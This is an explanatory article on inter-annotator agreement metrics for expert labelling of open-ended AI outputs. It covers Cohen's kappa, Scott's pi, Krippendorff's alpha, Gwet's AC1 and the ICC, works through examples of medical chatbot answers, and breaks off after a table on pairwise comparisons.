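# Inter-annotator agreement metrics for labelling open-ended AI outputs

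## What expert labels of open-ended AI outputs are and what agreement can show

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same items separately reach the same judgements. Researchers in psychology, medicine and the study of texts have measured it since at least the 1950s. It matters for artificial intelligence because much of what AI systems write has no answer key. Advice to a patient, a report or a mathematical proof can be worded in many ways, whether it is good or bad. Researchers and developers therefore ask experts to label these open-ended outputs to find out how good they are. A label is a recorded judgement of an output, and a labeller is a person who assigns labels for a dataset or an evaluation.

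Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to treat a baby with a high fever. The chatbot recommends extra feeds, light clothing and rest, but leaves out that an infant under three months old with a fever above 38°C needs emergency care. Two clinicians separately label the answer "safe" or "unsafe". The paediatrician labels it "unsafe" because the parents of a newborn might stay at home. The family doctor labels it "safe" because every sentence in it is true. They disagree because they have different ideas of what "safe" covers, not because either misread the answer.

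A rubric, a set of written criteria that labellers apply to each output, can settle some of this beforehand. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) told physicians to call an answer unsafe if one or more of its elements could harm a patient who acted on it. Their example was a chatbot recommending salty broth during an illness, which could harm a week-old baby. They also list the missing fever warning, but under a separate fault, "Missing Important Info". Whether that answer is also unsafe depends on whether an omission counts as an "element". In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a rule for advice on diabetic nerve pain that covers omissions. It requires a specific and plausible path from the answer to changed behaviour, delayed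 assessment, misuse of a medicine or product, or preventable injury. Failing to say when to seek help can meet that threshold, but vagueness or factual imprecision alone cannot. Under such a rule, the family doctor would have to change the label.

### Label formats

The narrowest format is a yes/no label on one criterion. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark (a standard set of test cases), has 30 such criteria for each case. For each criterion, the labeller decides only whether the answer does one particular thing, such as telling the parent when to go to hospital, and not how good the answer is. Much of the expert judgement goes into writing the criteria, so the labels miss any danger that nobody foresaw at that stage. Draelos and colleagues make this objection to HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, arguing that there are practically endless ways to give bad medical advice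 and a list can name only some of them.

A criterion may also be irrelevant to the output. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers. Clinicians first decided which safety criteria applied, then marked the chatbot's response as met, partly met or missed and cited the relevant turns of the conversation. Two clinicians can therefore disagree about whether suicide risk came up at all, before judging how well the chatbot handled it.

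An expert who rates an answer from 1 to 5 has to weigh different kinds of faults against each other and give one number. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes every point of its accuracy scale for answers about mouth ulcers. A 2 means significant errors or substantial omissions that could affect clinical appropriateness, and a 4 means minor omissions only. The descriptions help, but the labeller still has to decide when an omission stops being minor. With ordered categories, the names can state the harm standard. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, for example, clinicians chose among grades such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

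A pairwise preference records which of two outputs an expert judges better. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, people from the relevant occupation received a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The expert doesn't have to decide whether either output is good enough, so a preference is a poor safety label because one answer can be preferred even when both are dangerous.

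Labellers who mark passages must also decide where each fault begins and ends. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) instructs labellers to mark the smallest stretch of text that specifies the error, with only one error per mark. If a summary names two drugs that the patient never received, each drug gets its own mark. Without this rule, two labellers could find the same faults but count them differently. *PERCS* (2025), a dataset of AI-written medical summaries, avoids the boundary problem by comparing error labels sentence by sentence. Omissions are hard to label in either scheme because they leave nothing in the output to mark. In *OmitEHR* (2026), which concerns omissions from clinical summaries, clinicians instead labelled sentences in the patient's source notes.

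Written comments, the least restrictive format, let an expert name a fault that no rubric covers. But two experts may describe the same fault in different words, and somebody then has to decide whether they agree. A single labelling form often combines several formats. For example, the physicians working with Draelos and colleagues marked each answer acceptable or problematic, scored it from 1 to 5, tagged the faults of problematic answers and could add comments.

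### Where the labels go

Some labels become training data. *HelpSteer3* (2025) pairs people's written feedback on model responses with edits based on that feedback, so that models can learn to criticise and revise responses. ClinConsensus used physicians' yes/no labels to train an automated grader, an AI model that labels outputs in place of a person.

Researchers also use labels to check such graders. Mock and colleagues had three clinicians label each of 30 simulated conversations, compared two graders against those labels, and chose one to score 32,555 conversations. If the clinicians shared a mistake, it could affect the choice of grader and therefore every score in the evaluation.

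Expert labels can supply a benchmark's scores. Patwardhan and colleagues, for example, use experts' preferences to calculate how often a model's work beats a professional's. Labels can also determine what enters a benchmark, and the result then depends on the rule for combining them. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), two physicians checked each AI-generated question and answer against the patient's chart, and an answer could stay if at least one of them found nothing false, missing or irrelevant in it. Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) kept a doctor's answer to a patient's question in *BanTMedQA* only if two other doctors both endorsed it. The first rule would admit an answer with one favourable and one unfavourable label, and the second would exclude it.

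A developer deciding whether to release a medical chatbot, or a hospital deciding whether to adopt one, may consult the same kind of labels, though either decision depends on much more than the labellers judged. Wang and colleagues caution that their results, which come from single responses to 30 English prompts, do not show that the chatbots are ready for unsupervised use with patients.

### Why several people label the same output, and why they work apart

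When only one person labels each output, nobody can separate the qualities of the output from the habits of the labeller. To cover all their questions with limited capacity, Draelos and colleagues gave each question to exactly one physician, so nobody can calculate how often two physicians would have agreed. Each physician judged all four chatbots' answers to a question, so a strict physician was strict with all four, and the comparison between chatbots is less affected by differences in strictness. However, a stricter group of physicians would have labelled a higher overall share of answers unsafe.

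In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) ask whether data come from human idiosyncrasies that can't be reproduced or reflect properties of the items on which others could also agree. Their test is to give different people the same instructions and see whether they produce the same data. If they do, another group's labels could replace theirs. This inference requires a sample of items that resembles the whole collection and labellers of a kind that could be found elsewhere.

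Measuring agreement also requires labellers who work independently. If a family doctor sees a paediatrician's "unsafe" label before answering and defers to it, the second label adds no information. Labellers may share a rubric, training and worked examples, but not their answers. The five dental clinicians in the study by Wang and colleagues practised on a separate set of responses, then scored the real ones alone. The researchers locked those scores before the clinicians discussed their differences and settled on a common label, and they calculated agreement from the locked scores. Labels taken after a unanimous decision would show complete agreement whatever the clinicians had thought beforehand. For the same reason, *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, uses the ratings from before adjudication.

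An automated grader's verdict can influence a labeller just as a colleague's can. The annotators in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) wrote their own rubric and graded the model's solution before they saw the automated versions, and Mock and colleagues followed a similar order. Clues to which model wrote a response can also influence labellers, and these are harder to remove. The clinicians working with Wang and colleagues could see which chatbot had written each response, and the researchers acknowledge this might have swayed them. Two labellers who never speak could both mark down answers from a brand they distrust, which would raise their agreement for reasons unrelated to the answers. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files, but some models were still recognisable by their style.

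Labellers who trained in the same tradition may share blind spots, even with every cue hidden. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, warns that homogeneous expert groups can agree strongly and amplify a shared bias. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) similarly cautions that agreement among several models used as labellers does not necessarily imply that they are independent.

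### Reliability, validity and informativeness

Labels are reliable to the extent that other qualified labellers would produce the same ones. They are valid to the extent that they measure the property they are meant to measure. A label is informative if learning it changes the probability that the output has that property. Agreement between independent labellers is evidence that the labels are reliable, but people easily mistake it for evidence that they are valid or informative.

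In a hypothetical example, two clinicians label twelve chatbot answers about fever in babies. Six of the answers are dangerous because they omit the emergency warning.

*The clinicians agree and are right.* Both know the three-month rule and look for it, and they mark the same six answers unsafe, which are the dangerous ones. The labels are reliable and valid, so an answer's label shows whether it is dangerous.

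*The clinicians agree but are sometimes wrong.* Under the rubric, the clinicians mark an answer safe if it advises the parent to see a doctor "if worried". Four of the six harmless answers and two of the six dangerous ones contain that line. Both clinicians apply the rubric faithfully and agree on all twelve answers, but four labels are wrong, with two dangerous answers marked safe and two harmless ones marked unsafe. The labels record only whether an answer contains the stock phrase. They are still slightly informative about danger, since four of the six answers marked unsafe are dangerous, compared with half of the whole set.

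*They agree because they label everything the same.* Both clinicians mark all twelve answers safe, perhaps because they are tired or because most chatbot answers they have seen were fine. Agreement is again complete, but the labels carry no information, because an answer marked safe is just as likely to be dangerous as one drawn at random. If only one of the twelve answers is dangerous, eleven of the labels are correct, but they still don't help anyone find the dangerous answer.

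Observed agreement, the share of items on which labellers give the same label, is 100 percent in each case. Correcting for chance agreement can expose the uniform labels but not the faulty rubric, because the clinicians using that rubric do respond to something in the text. Wang and colleagues write that their own agreement coefficients "do not validate the underlying constructs", and James notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. To learn which situation they are in, researchers need evidence from outside the labels, such as an external reference or errors they planted themselves.

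Low agreement also needs careful interpretation. It can come from careless work, but the paediatrician and the family doctor disagreed because "safe" had no fixed meaning for omissions. One would discover this from their disagreement.

### Labellers and reviewers

A reviewer is a person whose approval decides whether an output may be used. For example, a clinician who labels chatbot answers for a benchmark acts as a reviewer when approving an AI-drafted message to a patient. The reading may be much the same in both tasks, but a wrongly approved message goes to the patient, often without anyone else checking it, whereas a wrong label is one of many and other labellers may outvote it.

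Some projects use both independent raters and reviewers. In EvoCowork, people rated outputs independently so that the researchers could measure agreement, while reviewers marked each task in a sample of the benchmark as pass, flag or reject. Flagged and rejected tasks were revised before release. *CALICO* (2026), a system for labelling texts with AI, treats the model's labels as drafts. Experts comment on the errors they see, and the system turns their comments into a proposed change to the model's instructions, which it saves only if a user approves. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals rank work without knowing who had made it, but they also estimated the savings if a professional checks a model's draft, has the model try again if the draft is unsatisfactory, and does the job alone if the model still fails. In that estimate the professional is a reviewer, because they know a machine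 wrote the draft and save time by accepting it.

Agreement figures describe labellers who are blinded, have a rubric, and often have ample time. A reviewer who approves outputs for use may have none of these, and the measure that matters for reviewers is sensitivity, the share of faulty outputs they flag. Two reviewers who approve everything agree perfectly but flag no faulty outputs. Their approval is a nominal sign-off, which means it has little or no effect on which faulty outputs get through.

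## Measuring agreement on yes/no and category labels

Suppose two experts separately label 100 chatbot answers "safe" or "unsafe", with these results:

| | Expert B: safe | Expert B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A: safe** | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| **Expert A: unsafe** | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| **Total** | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The two experts give the same label to 60 + 20 = 80 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Expert B is stricter, labelling 35 answers unsafe compared with Expert A's 25.

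An agreement of 0.80 is hard to judge, because the two experts would agree on some answers even if neither read them. Two people who choose between two categories by tossing a coin agree half the time. With three equally likely categories they agree a third of the time, so a form with fewer categories produces higher observed agreement. Uneven use of the categories also raises it. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures, Artstein and Poesio (2008) give an example in which 95 percent of items belong to one category. Two people who labelled at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of the items. An observed agreement of 90 percent would then be slightly worse than chance.

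Chance-corrected coefficients share one form. Let Ao be observed agreement and Ae be expected agreement, the share of items on which the labellers would agree if their labels were unrelated to the items. The most they could gain over chance is 1 − Ae, and what they actually gained is Ao − Ae. The coefficient is the second divided by the first:

coefficient = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For the table above, Ao is 0.80 for every coefficient, but the coefficients' values differ because statisticians have defined chance in different ways.

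### What counts as chance

**Bennett's S.** In 1954 Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein calculated chance agreement by assuming that every category is equally likely. With k categories, Ae is 1/k, which is 0.50 here, so S = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. The drawback is that adding a category nobody uses can raise S. If the form had also offered "unsure" and neither expert had ticked it, Ae would fall to 1/3 and S would rise to 0.70.

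**Scott's pi.** Scott pointed out this flaw in 1955 and proposed estimating the chance distribution from the labels themselves. The two experts chose "safe" for 75 + 65 = 140 of their 200 labels, a share of 0.70, and "unsafe" for the other 0.30. Two labels drawn at random with these probabilities match with probability 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58. Pi is therefore (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.524. Adding a category that neither expert uses does not change pi.

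**Cohen's kappa.** Cohen (1960) calculated chance agreement from each labeller's own distribution of labels instead of pooling the two distributions. Expert A says "safe" with probability 0.75 and Expert B with probability 0.65, so they would both say it by chance with probability 0.75 × 0.65. Adding the same product for "unsafe", 0.25 × 0.35, gives a chance agreement of Ae = 0.575, so kappa = (0.8 − 0.575)/(1 − 0.575) = 0.529.

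Kappa is never lower than pi, and the gap grows as the labellers' strictness diverges. If the 20 disputed answers had split ten each way, both coefficients would be 0.524. If Expert A had called all 20 safe and Expert B had called them all unsafe, pi would still be 0.524 but kappa would be 0.545. Some researchers find it paradoxical that kappa rises as labellers become less alike. Artstein and Poesio reply that kappa merely moves part of the disagreement caused by different strictness into expected agreement, and that whether this is desirable depends on the purpose. Often several experts label a small sample to test whether any one of them, or somebody else, could label the rest. A difference in strictness then makes the labels less reproducible, so Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha. They think kappa is a better guide to how far to trust the items on which labellers agree. Their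 example is an investor who consults an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst. The two rarely agree, but when both say "buy", their advice is more convincing than the same advice from two optimists.

**Krippendorff's alpha.** Krippendorff worked with disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − Do/De

Alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is observed disagreement and De is expected disagreement. Substituting 1 − Ao for Do and 1 − Ae for De gives the common form again. De is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200, without replacement, differ, which is 2 × 140 × 60 / (200 × 199) = 0.4221. Since Do is 0.20, alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.4221 = 0.526. Scott's method draws with replacement, which gives an expected disagreement of 0.42. For two labellers and plain categories, alpha is therefore pi with a small-sample correction.

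The table shows that alpha and Cohen's kappa are not exactly equivalent in this case, although James writes that they are mathematically equivalent when no labels are missing. With 10,000 outputs in the same proportions, alpha would fall to 0.524, the same as pi, while kappa would stay at 0.529. A difference of 0.005 rarely matters, but the difference can be much larger. If one expert called all 100 answers safe and the other called all of them unsafe, kappa would be 0 and alpha would be −0.99.

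**Gwet's AC1.** Gwet (2001) started from the idea that labellers guess on only some items, so that only agreement involving guesswork counts as chance. Two guesses among q categories match with probability 1/q. Gwet estimated how often guessing occurs from how evenly the labels are spread across the categories. The measure of spread is the sum of p(1 − p) over the categories, where p is a category's pooled share, divided by the largest value this sum could take. For the table, the sum is 0.42 and the maximum is 0.50, which gives 0.84. Multiplying by 1/2 gives Ae = 0.42, and AC1 = 0.38/0.58 = 0.655. The general formula is

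Ae = [sum of p(1 − p)] / (q − 1)

As labels become more lopsided, expected agreement falls under AC1's formula but rises under Scott's and Cohen's. When labels are heavily skewed, kappa can therefore be low despite high observed agreement. Researchers sometimes report AC1 in such cases, though whether it is the right remedy is disputed. Like S, AC1 can be inflated by unused categories. If q includes an "unsure" category that nobody used, AC1 for the table rises from 0.655 to 0.747.

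| Coefficient | How a labeller behaves by chance | Expected agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | Uses every category equally often | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Scott's pi | Follows the pooled shares | 0.580 | 0.524 |
| Cohen's kappa | Follows their own shares | 0.575 | 0.529 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Follows the pooled shares, drawn without replacement | 0.578 | 0.526 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Guesses on some items only | 0.420 | 0.655 |

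The same labels give results from 0.52 to 0.66 depending on the coefficient, so readers of a paper that reports "chance-corrected agreement of 0.65" need to know which coefficient it used.

### More than two labellers, and missing labels

Three or more labellers can partly agree on an answer, so Fleiss (1971) counted matching pairs. If two experts call an answer safe and a third calls it unsafe, one of the three pairs matches, and the answer scores 1/3. Observed agreement is the average score over all answers. Expected agreement comes from the pooled label shares, as in Scott's method. With two labellers, Fleiss' kappa equals Scott's pi, so it is 0.524 for the 100-answer table, compared with 0.529 for Cohen's kappa.

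Fleiss caused a good deal of confusion by calling his coefficient kappa, although it generalises pi. Artstein and Poesio found that studies claiming to extend Cohen's kappa to several labellers often report Fleiss' coefficient. A true extension of Cohen's kappa, which keeps a separate distribution for each labeller, appeared in 1982. The choice between the two matters less as the number of labellers grows. In an annotation study with 18 people, Artstein and Poesio compared alpha with a variant that used individual distributions and found no difference beyond the third decimal place.

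Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels on every output. Real projects often don't have this, for example because a physician drops out halfway or specialists label only the answers in their own field. Alpha has no such requirement, and Hayes and Krippendorff proposed it as the standard measure partly because of this generality.

In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through an example in which four observers sort 12 items into five categories but leave 7 of the 48 spaces blank. An item with m labels yields m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each weighted by 1/(m − 1) so that every label counts once. Three observers put the second item in category 2 and one puts it in category 3. Six of its 12 ordered pairs match and six don't, and each has a weight of one third, so the item adds 2 to the matches and 2 to the mismatches. The last item has only one label,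 which can't form a pair and is therefore excluded, even from the pool used to calculate expected disagreement.

That leaves 40 labels, of which 32 match. Observed disagreement is 8/40 = 0.20, the same as for the 100 chatbot answers, but alpha is 0.743 instead of 0.526. Alpha is higher because random labels spread over five categories would differ 78 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the safe/unsafe labels, so the same observed disagreement is a better result here.

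Alpha can be calculated when some labels are missing, but it cannot correct for bias in which ones are missing. If experts skip the answers they find hardest, the remaining labels will agree more than a full set would have.

### How 92 percent consensus can go with an alpha of 0.34

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports two very different measures of agreement for the same set of expert answers. Researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand collected the answers as a human standard to compare with AI models' appraisals of cancer research. They assigned three of seven experts to each of 24 papers on whether a virus related to one found in mice causes human breast cancer. Each expert answered 14 multiple-choice questions about a paper, which gave 336 sets of three answers. The researchers counted a set as consensus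 if at least two experts chose the same answer, which happened in 310 sets, or 92 percent. Krippendorff's alpha for the same questions was 0.34.

Much of the gap arises because two people out of three can easily match by chance. One question, on whether the paper had limitations as evidence, offered only "yes" and "no", so at least two experts had to agree. Most of the others had four options, and three people picking among four options at random will produce at least one match 62.5 percent of the time. Over all 14 questions, random answers would reach "consensus" on about 66 percent of sets. If one option is popular, with 70 percent of answers on it and 10 percent on each of the other three, chance alone would give 87 percent. The observed 92 percent is higher than either figure, but by far less than it first appears.

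Alpha also counts pairs, so a two-to-one split counts as only a third as much agreement as a unanimous vote. The median set was unanimous, but in at least a quarter of sets no more than one of the three pairs matched, so between about 64 and 81 percent of all pairs matched. If the researchers calculated alpha from all 336 sets together, an alpha of 0.34 implies that between 46 and 71 percent of pairs would have matched by chance.

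A third reason alpha may understate the experts' agreement is that, in its plain form, it treats any two different answers as equally far apart. For each of ten criteria of cancer causation, experts could say that a paper supported it, refuted it, left it uncertain or did not examine it. The study scored both of the last two answers as zero, but alpha still counted them as a disagreement when one expert chose one and a colleague chose the other. Direct contradictions, such as "supports" against "refutes", occurred in only 4 of the 336 sets. Weighted coefficients are designed for this kind of problem and give partial credit for near misses.

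The researchers decided that alpha did not reflect the broader trends in their data and replaced it with the average share of matching pairs, which is observed agreement without a correction for chance. This measure can show whether a model's answers match the experts' about as often as the experts' answers match one another, but a model that always chose the most popular option could also score well. The original figures are both sound, but they measure different things. The 92 percent means that three-way disagreement was rare. The 0.34 means that a different expert would often have given a different answer, which matters if a single expert's answers are to serve as the standard.

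### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often describe a coefficient with a word such as "substantial". Most of these words come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which labels values below 0 "poor", values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch devised this scale to discuss one example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted the same patients into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same grade for 43 percent of 149 Winnipeg patients and 48 percent of 69 New Orleans patients. The kappas were about 0.21 and 0.30, both "fair" on the scale. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", though useful as benchmarks for that discussion.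 They did not argue that labels with a kappa of 0.61 are good enough for any particular use.

The other common thresholds come from content analysis, the systematic study of texts. In a 1980 textbook, Krippendorff treated values above 0.800 as good reliability and those between 0.667 and 0.800 as enough for tentative conclusions. An influential 1996 paper by Carletta brought these figures into computational linguistics. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff's original wording about the lower limit was "highly tentative and cautious", and that by 2004 Krippendorff considered even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

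The two conventions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same score. A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" according to Landis and Koch, but too low even for tentative conclusions according to Krippendorff. The choice of coefficient can also change how agreement is rated. On the Landis and Koch scale, the two experts' agreement about the 100 chatbot answers is "moderate" when measured by kappa and "substantial" when measured by AC1.

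In *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, Gwet also objects that a fixed scale doesn't account for the number of items, labellers and categories in a study. A coefficient of 0.50 counts as "moderate" in any study, even though it isn't statistically distinguishable from zero in one with ten items, two labellers and two categories. In simulations, Gwet found that agreement between purely random ratings could be classed as "excellent" when the sample was small.

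How much agreement is enough also depends on what the labels are for. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta (2008), who trained machine-learning models on labels with different kinds of disagreement. The models could learn well from unreliable labels if the errors were random, because random errors have no pattern to learn. They had more trouble with highly reliable labels whose few disagreements followed a pattern. A developer can therefore predict little from the coefficient alone about how well an automated grader will learn from expert labels. Low agreement still matters because, as Artstein and Poesio add, successful learning doesn't show that the labels capture anything real.

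In their own projects, Artstein and Poesio found that only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, and they would choose that figure if they had to set a threshold. But they doubt that one cut-off suits every purpose, and note that studies of discourse have produced useful collections with values around 0.7. James cites a proposal by Wong and colleagues (2021) to drop universal cut-offs for complex or subjective tasks and instead compare agreement with what a replication of the same task achieves. This seems better for open-ended AI outputs, because a coefficient of 0.5 might reflect careless work on one rubric and the best that experts can do on another. It takes more work, because somebody has to run the labelling twice.

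Whatever standard they adopt, researchers can make the coefficient easier to judge by publishing the table of labels behind it, as Artstein and Poesio recommend. The 100-answer table shows that Expert B was stricter and that most of the disagreements were over answers Expert A considered safe, which readers couldn't learn from the coefficient of 0.529 alone.

### Putting an interval around a coefficient

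A coefficient from 100 outputs is an estimate, and another 100 would have given a somewhat different one. Testing whether the true value exceeds zero is not very useful, since trained experts should do far better than chance, and Cohen (1960) called it "trivial" to know merely that kappa is beyond chance. A confidence interval is more useful because it gives a range of plausible values. For kappa, there is a standard formula for calculating the interval from large samples. For alpha, Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff considers the distribution unknown and recommends bootstrapping, which estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

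For the 100 chatbot answers, a simple version works as follows:

1. Draw 100 answers at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some answers will appear twice or more and others not at all. Each answer keeps both of its labels, because separating them would destroy the agreement that one is trying to measure.
2. Calculate alpha for the new set, including a new value for expected disagreement.
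3. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the results.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5 percent and the highest 2.5 percent. The remaining range is a 95 percent interval.

The interval for alpha runs from about 0.33 to 0.70, around an estimate of 0.526. It spans what Landis and Koch call "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" agreement, and its upper end is above Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667. So 100 outputs with two labels each aren't enough to tell which description is right. The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of outputs, so halving it would take about 400 outputs.

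Gwet suggests accounting for this uncertainty before choosing a word. Starting from the top of the scale, one adds up the probabilities that the true coefficient lies in each band and stops once the total passes 95 percent. For the chatbot answers, the probability that alpha exceeds 0.40 is only about 90 percent, so the rule gives "fair", one step below the "moderate" that the estimate alone would give.

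The resampled units should be independent of each other. In the Witwatersrand study, the 14 answers that an expert gave about one paper are likely to be related, since an expert who distrusts the paper may mark it down on several questions. Resampling the 336 sets one by one would therefore make the interval too narrow. Resampling whole papers, with all their answers, would be better, although the interval would be wide with only 24 papers. Similarly, if a benchmark has several chatbots' answers to each prompt, one should resample prompts.

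Resampling outputs also leaves the labellers fixed. The interval from 0.33 to 0.70 shows how alpha might vary if the same two experts labelled other answers of the same kind. It doesn't show how much alpha might change with a different pair of experts, and we can't estimate that from data with only two labellers.

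## Measuring agreement on ratings, comparisons and written comments

When two experts rate a chatbot answer out of 5, plain kappa counts scores of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. Sets of codes, marked passages and written comments raise the same problem, because two annotators' responses can partly match. Any measure of agreement on these formats therefore needs a rule for how far apart two labels are, and changing that rule can change the result a great deal.

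### Ratings

Suppose two experts rate four answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Expert B** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Expert B is always one point stricter than Expert A, so the two never give the same rating. Observed agreement is therefore 0 and Cohen's kappa is −0.23, even though they rank the answers identically.

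**Weighted kappa**, which Cohen introduced in 1968, assigns a penalty to each gap between two ratings:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the size of the gap. With quadratic weights, it is the square of the gap, so one four-point gap counts as much as sixteen one-point gaps. Every observed gap is one point, so the average penalty is 1 under both schemes. Pairing each of Expert A's ratings with each of Expert B's gives the chance penalty, which is 1.5 with linear weights and 3.5 with quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is therefore 0.33 with linear weights and 0.71 with quadratic weights.

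**Krippendorff's alpha** handles ratings in the same way but uses a distance instead of a penalty. The interval distance is the squared difference between two ratings, and it gives an alpha of 0.71 here. It treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which is doubtful when the points stand for descriptions such as "significant errors" and "minor omissions only". The ordinal distance avoids this by counting how many of the collected ratings lie between the two being compared, and it gives an alpha of 0.73.

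An interval distance also keeps any weighting built into the scores. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) used it on scores that give a translation 5 penalty points for each major error, 1 for each minor error and 0.1 for each punctuation error. If one annotator finds one major error and another finds five minor errors, both scores are 5, so the two count as in complete agreement.

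**The intraclass correlation (ICC)** treats agreement as a share of variance. In *Intraclass correlation* (2019), Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen describe each rating as a sum of four parts: the overall mean, the amount by which this answer differs from the average answer, the rater's general leniency or strictness, and noise. The ICC is the variance between answers divided by the total variance. Its versions differ in what they include in the total:

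ICC(2,1) = answers / (answers + raters + noise)

ICC(3,1) = answers / (answers + noise)

For the four answers, the estimated variance is 1.67 between answers, 0.50 between raters and 0 for noise. ICC(2,1), which measures absolute agreement, is 1.67/2.17 = 0.77. ICC(3,1), which measures consistency, leaves out the difference in strictness and equals 1. The ordinary correlation between the two experts' ratings is also 1.

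The right version depends on how the ratings will be used. If a hospital will use only answers rated 4 or higher, Expert A would let two answers through and Expert B one, so the difference in strictness matters and ICC(2,1) is the better guide. If the same two experts rate every chatbot and the aim is only to rank the chatbots, ICC(3,1) is enough. Liljequist and colleagues advise calculating both, because a large gap between them shows that some raters are systematically stricter. ICC(1,1) suits studies in which different people rate each answer, but Liljequist and colleagues consider it misleading when a fixed set of raters differ in strictness.

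*k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) cites a 1973 proof that kappa with quadratic weights is equivalent to the ICC. The values of 0.71 and 0.77 above differ only because there are just four answers. With 400 answers in the same pattern, both would be 0.71.

Because the ICC is a share of the total variance, it also depends on how varied the answers are. Suppose raters and noise together contribute a variance of 0.5. If the answers range from dreadful to excellent and have a variance of 1.5, the ICC is 0.75. If a developer improves the chatbot until the variance between answers is 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.33, even if the same raters work with the same care. An ICC from one set of outputs therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

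### Averaging several ratings

Many benchmarks use the average of several ratings instead of any one person's. Averaging k independent ratings divides the noise variance by k, so the average is more reliable than its parts. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the gain, where r is the reliability of a single rating:

reliability of the mean of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.40, the mean of three ratings has a reliability of 1.2/1.8 = 0.67. Reaching 0.80 would take six raters, and 0.90 would take fourteen.

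Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on WordSim-353, a benchmark in which 13 people rated how similar the words in each of 353 pairs are. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the mean of all 13 had a reliability of 0.95. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings for every pair and compared them. Agreement between the two sets was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for the 13-person means. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula predicted well how agreement rose between these two values as more ratings were averaged. However, the formula applies to means, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on categories.

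They recommend reporting both figures. The reliability of the mean describes the scores a benchmark publishes, while the single-rater figure describes the labelling process. The distinction matters if a panel of five sets a benchmark's scores but one clinician will judge each output in use, because readers can infer little about that clinician's reliability from the panel's 0.90.

Averaging ratings can't remove an error that all the raters share. Liljequist and colleagues show that adding the same constant to every rater's bias leaves every ICC unchanged, so a panel that rates every answer a point too high gets the same ICC as one that doesn't. Shared errors about particular answers are worse, because they count towards the ICC as real differences between answers. Suppose that ratings have a total variance of 10, of which 2 reflects quality, 2 reflects a liking for long answers that all the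 raters share, and 6 is noise. The single-rater ICC is 0.40. The mean of 100 raters has an ICC of 0.99, but only about half of its variance reflects quality, and nearly all the rest reflects the shared liking for long answers.

### Comparisons and ties

When experts compare two outputs, each label is "A is better", "B is better" or "no preference" (a tie). Observed agreement is a strict measure because it treats "A" against a tie as just as serious a disagreement as "A" against "B". A more lenient measure counts a tie as agreement with any label. Researchers can also discard pairs with a tie, or use weighted kappa with a tie placed halfway between the two preferences.

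Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried several of these measures on the same labels. They took 720 prompts from a dataset published by Anthropic, each with two model responses, and had 33 computer science students label them in two formats. In one, a student rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, the student saw both responses, chose the better one or neither, and said whether it was a little or much better. Two students labelled each prompt in both formats, at different times and in a different order. Dsouza and Kovatchev derived preferences from the separate ratings by checking which response was rated higher.

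| Agreement between the two students | Rated separately | Compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference, or both had none | 54% | 59% |
| As above, or either had no preference | 86% | 81% |
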